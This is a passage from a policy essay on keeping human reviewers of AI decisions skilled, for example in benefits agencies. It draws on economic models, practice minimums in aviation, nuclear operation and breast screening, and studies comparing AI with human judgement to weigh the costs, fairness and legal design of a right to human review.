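Newcomers need routine cases to learn from unless they can learn the job by checking the AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests something like this for call centres, where recruits would start by supervising and correcting AI output, and each stage of their career would still build the judgement that a senior post requires. The paper assumes that this kind of work teaches judgement, and it leaves open whether firms would redesign careers in this way or hire fewer juniors. The example agency would also be short of appeals for trainees to learn from. Three trainees a year would need 6,400 of the 9,800 reviews, so about two in three claimants who asked for a human would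 get a trainee.

Caseworkers could instead check AI decisions that nobody has disputed. They would see ordinary files, but with the answer already filled in, and nobody has tested whether they learn as much that way.

### Why a better checker can leave people less able

The pool condition gives the amount of practice an agency would need, while Gan and Gan's model deals with how much an organisation would choose to provide. In the model, the organisation has to catch a particular kind of error with basic evidence that anyone could use, an automated checker, and the trained skill of its staff. Skill fades by 15 per cent a period unless the organisation rebuilds it by holding back routine work for practice or paying for training. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, and its failures tend to last several periods.

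The model scores each source of evidence by the square of its sensitivity, d′, and adds the scores. Basic evidence scores 0.25, the weakest checker in the illustration scores 2.25, and the strongest scores 16. Reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of good work in every case.

An organisation with a better checker pays for less practice because it gets far less for the money while the checker works. With the weak checker and no trained staff, it would detect about 47 per cent of errors, and adding skill worth 5.12 would raise that to 87 per cent. With the strong checker and no trained staff, it would already detect 99.1 per cent, and the same amount of skill would raise that only to 99.9 per cent.

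The table shows what Gan and Gan's simulated organisations choose after a long period with a working checker, and how well they perform when the checker fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | all | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
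| Strongest | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These values are simulated, not observed failure rates. The organisations start to rebuild at once, and the one with the strongest checker closes most of the gap within ten periods. That organisation drops routine practice completely but keeps a little training, because the first hours of training are cheaper than practice in this model.

Each organisation bears the full loss from the errors it misses and expects its staff's skill to fade. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8 per cent against 15.0), but it misses more during outages (41.3 per cent against 23.0). A manager could reasonably defend using the strongest checker by pointing to the lower average, though that average would not much help a claimant whose case falls in an outage.

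Agencies that decide claims may have weaker incentives to maintain reviewers' skill than the model's organisations, because the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with the intermediate checker that bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much trained skill, and it detects 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent when the checker first fails.

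One alternative is to require organisations to keep a minimum level of skill. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough to detect half of all errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, this costs a fully accountable organisation nothing extra, since it would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15 per cent to the organisation's costs, but those costs are so much lower to begin with that the strongest checker plus the minimum is still cheaper than either of the others alone. On these numbers, an organisation could afford to spend some of its savings from automation on keeping skilled people. An organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm would pay more for the same minimum, so it has more reason to resist one.

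The organisation can also accept more false alarms during an outage. If staff who normally use the strongest checker wrongly rejected 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent, they would detect 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5 per cent. A benefits office would then overturn many correct refusals, which is expensive but may be tolerable for a few weeks.

The central result depends on people adding information while the checker works, and on the checker making that information less valuable. Gan and Gan accept that some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and that better tools could then lead an organisation to keep more skill. The model also leaves out automation bias.

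Another limitation matters more for review rights. In the model, everybody knows when the checker has failed, so rebuilding can begin. But an AI could wrongly refuse claims supported by an unfamiliar kind of medical evidence while the office believes everything is working. A claimant who appeals then depends on the reviewer's own skill, and that reviewer could be as poorly prepared as the staff in the table's last row, without the recovery that follows.

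### What if skill matters only when the machine fails?

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead models a firm that chooses how much to involve a worker whose output is worse than the AI's. Involving her lowers output now but builds her skill for when the AI can't do the job. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

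In the basic version of Singh and colleagues' model, people's skill matters only as a fallback, and how often the firm needs it depends on the machine's reliability, not its capability. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, human skill also contributes while the machine works, so a more capable machine is enough to reduce investment in people. If appeals under a right to human review were mostly about cases the AI could not handle, an agency would have reason to keep its reviewers in practice until such cases became rare. If reviewers mostly double-checked decisions the AI usually gets right, the agency would lose interest in their skill as soon as the AI improved.

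Singh and colleagues also ask which workers the firm would give practice. When workers can't easily leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn before they are useful as a fallback. When workers can move to a competitor that pays similar wages, the firm may prefer to invest in people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because they care most about jobs that build their skill. That would help to keep experienced reviewers but leave newcomers with less practice. If workers care little about how much a job teaches them, mobility instead reduces investment in everyone's skill, because another employer may get the benefit. Banks that expect to hire trained loan officers from one another are close to that case.

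Singh and colleagues do not fit this two-period theoretical model to data. It does suggest that an agency's total hours of practice could look sufficient even if most of them went to the wrong people for sustaining the pool of reviewers.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

Gan and Gan show that when training takes time, it is not enough for an agency to promise to train more reviewers if it ever needs them. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to have any effect. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it falls short on every decision but the first. To still have 1 in the last period before the training takes effect, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

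With a survival rate q and a lag of L periods, the starting stock has to be q^−(L−1) times the required level. The starting stock grows quickly as the lag gets longer, and at the same loss rate, a lag of ten periods would require about 2.58 times the required level. This result is arithmetic and not a forecast, because Gan and Gan chose the loss rate and the time unit for convenience.

The same arithmetic applies to the number of reviewers. Suppose the agency with 40 reviewers has stopped training new ones, who take five years to become competent. If 8 per cent of its reviewers leave every year, it will have about 29 by the fifth year after it restarts training, just before the first newcomers are ready. To have 40 at that point, it would need 56 on the day it restarted, so an agency that had let its pool shrink to the minimum would fall short.

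The reserve can be smaller if new reviewers are already in training, if existing reviewers can recover their skill by working without the machine, or if the agency can borrow qualified people. The agency can also make claimants wait, but a person who waits five years for a disability appeal has little right to review in practice.

### How long before a shortage shows?

Li Gan models the supply of experienced evaluators, people who can judge whether work is correct, with a simple rule:

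S(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + μ × N(t − L)

S is the number of senior evaluators, δ is the share who leave each year, N is the number of newcomers, μ is the share of newcomers who eventually become seniors, and L is the number of years that takes. If an employer takes on fewer newcomers today, S doesn't change for L years, then falls slowly towards a lower level. With δ at 3.3 per cent, the gap between S and that level halves about every 21 years.

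In the example agency, 8 per cent of reviewers leave each year and 3.2 new ones replace them. Suppose junior caseworkers normally take ten years to become reviewers, and the agency halves its intake of them in 2027. It would still have 40 reviewers in 2037, but the number would then fall towards 20. It would reach about 30 in 2045, when the managers who made the decision would probably have left. Thirty reviewers could handle only 7,500 of the 9,800 annual reviews.

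A second equation in the paper describes how skilled each senior evaluator is. It assumes that people learn to judge work by doing it, so checking alone adds nothing to their skill. Any model in which juniors become seniors predicts fewer seniors when employers hire fewer juniors, but only a model in which practice creates skill also predicts that each remaining senior will be worse at finding errors. To test the critics' second premise, researchers would therefore have to measure how well individual reviewers perform as well as how many there are.

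Gan runs an illustrative scenario in which the loss of practice began in 2022. Adding lags of 6, 10 and 15 years gives 2028, 2032 and 2037 as the dates when the number of senior evaluators would begin to fall below its old path. The size of the fall depends on assumptions. The prediction is untested because the data end in 2025, before any of these dates.

Better evidence exists on whether employers have started to hire fewer juniors, which would be the first step. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose work Gan describes, used résumé data on about 65 million American workers. At firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, mostly because hiring slowed. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds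 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work.

Other findings weaken the case that AI affects hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs people can do from home, and that the apparent effect of AI on hiring often disappears after accounting for remote work. Gan's own comparison of younger and older workers in an American household survey found no effect, though the survey doesn't observe hiring. All of these studies cover a wide range of white-collar work, so the results may be quite different in a public agency that still recruits trainees under a fixed staffing plan.

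*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) also finds a shortage, but with a different cause. It simulates a firm with juniors and seniors in which AI covers a growing share of the tasks. Junior jobs fall until 2027, then juniors with AI take over work that seniors used to do, at about a third of the cost. In the baseline, juniors' share of the staff rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by working without help on tasks that the AI doesn't cover, and those tasks keep getting scarcer. In 2032, the number of seniors falls below what the firm needs.

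The firm could therefore have a growing proportion of juniors and still train too few successors, so a headcount of young caseworkers would be misleading. The loss would also be hard to see in the accounts, because the firm leaves only 1.5 per cent of its work undone in 2035 and 9 per cent in 2050. The timing depends heavily on how fast AI takes over work that requires experience, and Catrinescu acknowledges having no measurement of that rate.

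Catrinescu would give juniors the work that AI doesn't cover and make them answerable for it. Reviewers would then train mostly on difficult claims, from which it is hard to learn what a normal claim looks like. The pool condition assumes instead that the agency reserves for people some ordinary claims that the AI could have decided. An agency may need to do both if it can't find enough difficult claims for training.

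Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also treat expertise as a stock that people build up through routine work, and call the gap that automation leaves the "Missing Junior Loop". They are more hopeful than Catrinescu about simulated practice, which they think AI could make cheaper and faster. They also describe a problem for people late in their careers, as experts' corrections become training data for the system that replaces them. In a review system, a reviewer's written reasons for overturning a refusal could stop the AI from repeating the mistake. But as the AI improves, she may receive fewer appeals, and if reviews are her only practice, she will get less of it.

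A shortage of reviewers can also reduce how much checking institutions will pay for. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that as fewer juniors gain deep experience, the pool of evaluators shrinks and each check costs more, so institutions will find fewer checks worth the money. An agency legally obliged to offer reviews can't refuse to do them, but it can make each one shorter, which raises c in the pool condition. If the example agency cut the time for each review to a tenth, and each reviewer handled 2,500 cases a year instead of 250, the calculation would allow AI to decide 99.8 per cent of cases. The pool would look easier to sustain because reviewers were doing less to find errors in each case.

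## What can keep reviewers in practice, and who will pay for it?

An agency that shortens its reviews to save money may well cut its reviewers' practice for the same reason. In a few dangerous jobs, regulators don't leave that choice to employers. They set practice floors, which require workers to do a minimum amount of the task in a set period to stay qualified.

### What existing practice floors require

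Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section, a US airline may not use a pilot who has not made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aeroplane, or in an approved simulator, in the preceding 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach down to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres and must then certify that the pilot is proficient.

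This floor counts activity and tests only pilots who have lapsed, though airlines also check their pilots under other rules. It does not require pilots to fly any set part of each landing by hand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* section for commuter and charter flights is stricter and requires the pilot in command to have made the landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". A floor for reviewers would need similar wording. Otherwise, an officer could click through 500 of the AI's decisions and count them as her own.

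Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules, an operator at a US power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short can return only after 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant. Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and a written examination as part of a training programme that repeats at least every two years.

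Operators also have to carry out or simulate certain procedures each year, including a shutdown, a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. The equivalent for a benefits reviewer might be an annual exercise in which the AI has relied on an out-of-date database.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 examinations in 24 months. A doctor who falls short must read 240 under supervision, or enough to bring the total up to 960, whichever is less, so someone who has read none for two years needs only 240. The rules also require continuing education, but they do not require a test of how accurately the doctor reads.

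England sets a higher minimum. The NHS Breast Screening Programme, in guidance updated in 2024, expects each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, including 1,500 as the first of the two people who read every mammogram. The quota for first readings is useful because a second reader may already know what the first decided. Readers must also take part in external tests and compare the results each year with their performance at work.

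Nobody derived the 5,000 from evidence about accuracy. According to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), it originally came from expert opinion, and Australia sets the minimum at 2,000. The study analysed the records of 759 English readers over three years, and estimated how their results varied with the number of cases they read:

| Cases read per year | Women the reader recalls for more tests | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who have cancer |
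|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Busier readers found no more cancers than less busy ones, but they sent fewer healthy women for tests. The unaided law students in the Los Angeles experiment also tended to raise false alarms. If benefits work is similar, extra practice might mainly stop reviewers from overturning correct refusals. That would save the agency money but do little for a claimant whose refusal was wrong.

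The study left out people who had read fewer than 1,000 cases in three years, so it can't show how someone who handles one case a month would perform. It also did not follow up cancers that both readers missed. As with any comparison of busy and less busy readers, higher volume may not have caused the better results.

### Reserving cases for people

A reserved caseload is a set of routine cases that an agency keeps for humans to decide. The agency could send a random sample of incoming claims to its officers and switch the AI off for those claims. If officers or the software picked the claims, the sample would be unrepresentative. A random sample also lets the agency keep comparing its officers' decisions with the AI's.

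The best evidence that a reserved caseload would keep people skilled is that pilots with more recent practice fly more precisely. This is only a correlation, and flying is partly a physical skill. No trial has tested a reserved caseload with case officers. The staffing cost is easier to estimate. The hypothetical agency in the previous section left 26,400 of its million cases to people. If 500 caseworkers once decided all million, at 2,000 each a year, the reserved cases would occupy about 13 people.

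Agencies that want people to see every case can have officers decide before they see the AI's answer, which is the remedy for automation bias. Ghanem notes that in software security, a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it.

English breast screening has a version of this called blind reading, in which the computer system hides the first reader's result from the second. The programme's guidance cites a 2015 study suggesting that blind reading finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms, and it notes that the accompanying paperwork can reveal the first result. The study looked at accuracy at the time of reading, so it doesn't show whether blind readers keep their skill longer. Requiring officers to decide before they see the AI's answer also takes time, and a busy officer can get around the rule by entering any answer. An agency that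 required it for a random one case in ten would lose less time and could check whether officers' first answers were serious.

### Exercises, planted cases and tests

An agency can make mock files from old claims whose correct answers it knows. Simulated practice may work better for claims than for flying, because a benefits officer's real work is often also a file on a screen. A mock hearing would be harder to make convincing. The reactor rules accept a simulator only if its controls closely resemble those of the plant.

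The evidence that exercises maintain a skill comes from airport security, where officers look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that several studies found that officers need both initial and recurrent computer-based training to achieve and maintain high detection. International regulations require both. But recognising the shape of a gun is more like reading a mammogram than weighing two conflicting medical reports.

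Exercises are most useful for supplying cases that people rarely see in ordinary work, such as cancers in breast screening. PERFORMS, a British test scheme for breast screening readers, uses deliberately difficult cases to stretch people who screen regularly, and it discourages trainees from taking part. An agency could likewise give experienced reviewers hard mock files and newcomers plenty of ordinary claims.

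People may also behave differently in an exercise. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* cites the criticism that readers may decide differently when they know no patient's care depends on the answer. Seeded cases largely avoid this problem because they appear unannounced in the ordinary queue.

Airports use planted tests on a large scale. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how a system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. If her monthly results fall below a set standard, she has to take remedial training. The system gives officers the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expertise required.

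The planted images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visual flaws and implausible scenes could make the system less effective. A reviewer might similarly recognise a planted benefits claim because it has no earlier correspondence with the claimant. An agency could copy a real claim and change one fact, but somebody who knows the work has to choose a fact that matters. Planting one file for every ten real ones would also add about a tenth to the reviewer's workload.

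Seeded cases and formal tests mainly reveal lost skill, so an agency also needs a plan for reviewers who do badly. English screening provides a model. Its information system plots each reader's cancer detection rate against her recall rate and compares both with the national average. Under the guidance, a reader who finds many cancers but recalls too many women should go back over her false alarms. A reader with more worrying results may need to retrain at an accredited centre.

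Gan and Gan suggest combining a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum, as the reactor rules do. They would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers need to catch, not on hours worked. An agency that found its reviewers could catch eight in ten wrongful refusals after 200 practice cases a year would have no reason to require 500. It would need some years of test results before it could set the minimum this way.

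### Rotation and shared pools

English breast screening also has people who resemble appeal reviewers. When the two readers disagree about a mammogram, a third person or a small panel arbitrates. An arbitrator who decides alone must meet the full quota of 5,000 cases, including 1,500 first readings, and attend the clinics where women come back for tests, and should ideally have at least two years' experience in breast screening. The guidance says that arbitrators' skill comes from experience and from continuous feedback in those clinics. It cites no trial to support this, but the programme evidently did not want people who saw only disputed cases to make its final decisions.

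A benefits agency could follow the same principle by having its reviewers spend two days a week deciding new claims. They would keep seeing ordinary files, and the agency would get useful work from the practice. The main cost would be hiring more reviewers, because each would hear fewer appeals. The agency would also have to keep reviewers away from appeals against decisions that they or their close colleagues had made, which is difficult in a small office.

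Small offices could share reviewers. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance on remote reading allows one screening service to read another's images only if all the readers at the assisting service still meet their own minimum, and it makes both services responsible for this. Without such a condition, every agency might expect to borrow reviewers while none of them trained any.

Sharing reviewers works only if their skill transfers from one kind of decision to another. The American rules on minimum practice are written as if much of it doesn't, since a reactor operator's licence covers a single facility and a pilot's landings must be in the type of aeroplane she will fly. A reviewer who practises on housing claims may have learned to weigh evidence of income but not of disability. A shared pool would therefore probably need a separate minimum for each kind of decision, which would cancel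 some of the saving.

### Is a reserved caseload fair?

Suppose the AI decides 2 per cent of routine claims wrongly and people decide 5 per cent wrongly. In the 26,400 claims that the example agency reserves for people, they will make 1,320 mistakes where the AI would have made 528. Claimants in the reserved group may also wait weeks for an answer that others get the same day. They can reasonably object that the agency has given them worse service to train reviewers for someone else.

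The benefit to other claimants may not outweigh this harm. If one in ten of the agency's 9,800 reviewed decisions is wrong, practised reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors correct 784 of them, while unpractised reviewers who catch 20 per cent correct 196. The reserved caseload therefore leads to 588 more corrections but causes 792 mistakes. If people got only 4 per cent of the reserved cases wrong, it would cause 528 mistakes, slightly fewer than it corrects. All of these numbers are invented, but they show that a reserved caseload can cause more mistakes than it corrects if the AI is much more accurate than the staff.

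A defender could reply that everyone gains from competent reviewers, including the people whose claims the agency reserves, and that a lottery gives each claimant the same small chance of being chosen. Hospitals ask something similar of patients when a trainee operates under supervision. But spreading the burden evenly doesn't make it worth bearing, and a person who needs the money this month has a particularly strong complaint about the delay.

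The agency could instead reserve for its officers the claims of people who ask for a human. That would remove most of the unfairness, because those people have chosen the slower route. But people who expect the AI to refuse them have more reason to ask, so the officers would see an unrepresentative sample of claims. Too few people might also volunteer.

Duplicate deciding is a better answer. The AI and an officer decide the same claim without seeing each other's decision, and the AI's decision goes out at once. If the officer disagrees, a third person examines the file and can correct the decision. The officer gets the same practice, but the claimant no longer has to wait for her or bear the consequences of her mistakes.

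With the same error rates, and if the AI and the officers made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 1,800 of the 26,400 claims, and the AI would be wrong in about 500 of those. Some of the people it wrongly refused would never have appealed, so the practice would also correct errors that a right to review would miss. But the AI and the officers probably struggle with the same files, so fewer of the AI's mistakes would be found.

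Breast screening again provides the closest evidence. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* reports that a second reader increases cancer detection by about 10 per cent. A second reader also increases recalls if there is no way to settle disagreements between the two, which is a reason to pay for a third opinion.

In duplicate deciding, an officer who knows that the AI's answer has already gone out may take less care, as people may in a test. She has more reason to be careful if her disagreements regularly change decisions and she learns what the third person concluded. The third opinions would add roughly one person to the 13 already working on the reserved claims.

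### Why organisations have little reason to pay

If each of those 14 people costs the agency €60,000 a year, the scheme costs €840,000, or 84 cents per claim. That is under 3 per cent of the €30 million that 500 caseworkers would cost at the same rate. On the previous section's figures, the share would rise to about 12 per cent if appeals were five times as common. Most agencies could probably pay either amount from what automation saves them.

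An agency may still refuse to pay for practice because its managers see no benefit from the spending. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bears too small a share of the harm from errors never trains anyone. The threshold is about 6 per cent if outages of the automated checker occur at random, and about 3 per cent if they tend to last, because new skills are then useful for longer.

A benefits agency could easily fall below that threshold. When it wrongly refuses a claim and nobody appeals, it saves the money. An insurer is in the same position, and may worry less about its reputation if its competitors use similar software.

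Internal pressure can also make review ineffective after an organisation has paid for it. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare claimants' reported income with their tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many approved them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Practice hours would be an obvious thing to cut under such targets.

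The EDPS also reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Skilled reviewers may therefore leave unfair decisions in place if they work for the organisation that made them. This is another reason for a shared pool with its own budget and managers.

### What the law could require

Legislators could make organisations liable for more of the harm their mistakes cause, but even a company that pays for all of it will weigh the cost of practice against how often it expects to need skilled people. Gan and Gan point out that a company can seldom tell from its own history how common rare failures are. A legal minimum amount of practice does not depend on the company's estimate.

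The minimum could be a condition of using the AI. Aviation law forbids an airline to use a pilot who is out of practice and forbids the pilot to serve, so both have a reason to keep track of the pilot's practice. US reactor operators must pass tests to renew their licences, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve the training programme and can set the examinations itself. A regulator could allow an insurer's software to refuse claims only while enough of the insurer's reviewers have passed an unaided test. If too few passed, the software could still approve claims, but a person would have to decide the rest. Refusals would become slower and more expensive for the insurer until it had trained its staff.

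In Britain, ministers might be able to do some of this without a new Act, because they can already specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could say that a reviewer's approval counts only if the reviewer has decided a minimum number of similar cases unaided in the past year.

A minimum caseload does little if nobody enforces it. English mammogram readers have had a quota of 5,000 since the screening programme began, yet *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* found that 42 per cent of the readers it studied fell short. In 2016 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported a more basic problem at airports, some of which had not sent all their planted-image results to the national database as policy required, because their software was incompatible and results did not upload automatically. The American aviation auditors had also found that the regulator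 couldn't tell how often pilots flew by hand. An agency would avoid much of this trouble if it built its case software to record who decided each claim and whether that person had seen the AI's answer.

To let outsiders judge its reviewers, the agency could publish each year how many cases they decided unaided, and what share of wrong decisions and what share of right ones they overturned in tests with and without the AI. An independent body should choose the test cases, since an agency that picks its own has an incentive to pick easy ones. Results for the whole pool would be enough, and ranking named reviewers could make people avoid the job or refuse to overturn anything doubtful.

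Legislators could also fund practice directly by charging a small fee for each automated decision and putting the money in a shared pool. This would address the problem of employers that train nobody and hire from those that do, because they would pay the same fee as everyone else. A public agency would ultimately pay the fee out of taxes, so a protected line in its budget would be simpler. Either way, the law has to tie the money to practice and test results, or the money could go to courses instead.

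Courts could press for some of this without new legislation. Under the European guidelines, review by someone who lacks competence does not count as human involvement. If an agency claims its reviewer was competent, a judge could ask for her recent practice records and unaided test results. An agency with no such records might fail to convince the judge.

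## Does a right to human review still make sense if the machine judges better?

Practice floors and reserved caseloads are worth paying for only if practised reviewers improve the decisions. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than even a practised person, an agency that trains reviewers seems to be paying to preserve a worse judge. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq gives an example of the harm a preference for human judgement can do. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped it and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

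Doctors have begun to ask the same question about themselves. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, notes that AI alone can outperform doctors with access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. This contradicts the principle in medical computing that a person and a computer together do better than either alone.

### A right to a good machine instead

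Huq considers several possible justifications for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. On accuracy, he observes that American courts do not promise anyone a correct decision. The Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct decision even when reviewing death sentences, and due process requires only that the procedure as a whole keep the risk of error acceptably low. Huq thinks machines will often come closer to that standard on tasks that both people and machines can do. If a machine's errors fall mostly on one racial group, returning to human decisions may produce the same unfair pattern with more errors.

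Huq is also sceptical that people have a strong interest in taking part for its own sake. American law lets criminal defendants represent themselves, but most act through a lawyer, so he thinks the law mainly protects their choice of lawyer. Some scholars argue that the state's moral claim on citizens depends on their personal participation. Huq admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to this argument, though he doesn't find it compelling.

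Human decisions can have wider benefits, such as slowing the use of state power or leaving room for a rule to develop. Huq accepts this, but thinks an individual right is a poor way to secure them because it depends on who happens to complain. He suggests frequent audits to guard against blind trust in machines.

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The system must at least avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details for later work. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. If a calibrated score gives 100 people a 10 per cent risk of reoffending, about 10 of them will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk scores report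 calibration, so a defendant might struggle to prove even the simplest breach.

Huq's right would do little for a person whom a good system wrongly refuses. If an AI gets 2 per cent of 100,000 refusals wrong, it may meet every reasonable standard while 2,000 people go without money they are owed. Because the system as a whole is good, Huq's right would give them no grounds to reopen their cases. Appeals are meant for these people, so a defender of review can accept everything Huq says about average accuracy and still want a right to appeal.

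Huq would not let machines make decisions that require ethical judgement, or those where there is nothing suitable to predict. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment is partly a moral judgement, so his rule might leave many ordinary cases with people, who would then keep their skills. But he was writing about tools that predict outcomes from past data. A modern language model can read the claimant's letter and write a reasoned decision about her excuse, so an agency may no longer see a technical obstacle to automating such cases.

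### Does the AI really judge better?

Medicine offers the clearest comparisons because specialists can often agree on the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked on complex written cases with or without GPT-4. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences.

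| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (average accuracy) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the doctors' performance, even though GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. The researchers suggested that doctors might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this. In the later trial, clinicians improved with AI, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone could be due to chance. *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, also found that doctors improved with AI, but they did not match the AI alone.

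Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used cases based on general doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Each of 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for six patients, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the recorded conversations, the AI had often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out.

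The doctors also thought of appropriate steps that the AI had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. A general doctor can therefore contribute something useful that a stronger AI misses. But a treatment plan can include both sets of ideas, whereas a reviewer usually has to uphold a refusal or overturn it. Her extra knowledge helps only if she can tell when she is right and the machine is wrong.

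The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The results varied widely, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, with only small human checks.

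An earlier analysis by the same team bears more directly on the objection. Margondai and colleagues report that a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (by 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (by 0.54). If reviewers follow the same pattern, they will stop improving decisions and start making them worse as the AI gets better. However, most of those experiments used older, simpler systems, and people generally worked on the whole range of cases, whereas reviewers see only disputed decisions.

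AI is less clearly better than people at adjudication. In *AR-BENCH* (2026), people did substantially better than the AI models at finding, classifying and correcting errors in court judgments, on a sample of 150. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal body. One model answered up to 88.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly when it could search legal texts, but across the models, less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning in written judgments was accurate. Newer models may do much better on both tests.

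For bail, the answer depends on the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent. But they describe another study in which a widely used risk score wrongly flagged more defendants than judges did on their own. An agency can't assume that its own system is one of the better ones.

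### Accuracy where the machine is wrong

Even if the AI judges better on average, a human reviewer can still be useful, because she reviews only some of its decisions. Her usefulness depends on how many errors she corrects and how many she introduces in the decisions that reach her.

Let p be the share of contested decisions that are wrong, H her hit rate and F her false-alarm rate. She reduces the number of errors if Hp is greater than F(1 − p), which means that:

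p/(1 − p) > F/H

A skilled reviewer who overturns 80 per cent of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of right ones does more good than harm if more than about 6 per cent of contested decisions are wrong. If she loses skill and overturns only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

The AI might get 1 per cent of all its refusals wrong, but 10 per cent of those that people appeal. If the skilled reviewer checked 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, she would correct eight errors but introduce about 50, so she is less accurate than the AI on average. In 1,000 appeals, she would correct 80 errors and introduce 45. The average accuracy of people and machines therefore doesn't settle whether review is worthwhile.

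The deskilled reviewer would correct 20 errors in those appeals and introduce 45, so if accuracy were all that mattered, the agency would do better to abolish her job. If the critics are right about the loss of skill and nobody restores it, their argument strengthens Huq's case for giving up the right.

Even a skilled reviewer can do more harm than good if the AI improves enough. If only 2.5 per cent of appealed refusals were wrong, she would correct 20 in every 1,000 and wrongly overturn 49. But a wrongful refusal may leave somebody unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money. If a wrongful refusal counts as three times as bad, the error rate above which her work is worthwhile falls to about 2 per cent, so she would still do more good than harm. Legislators ought to choose that weight, since it depends on who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

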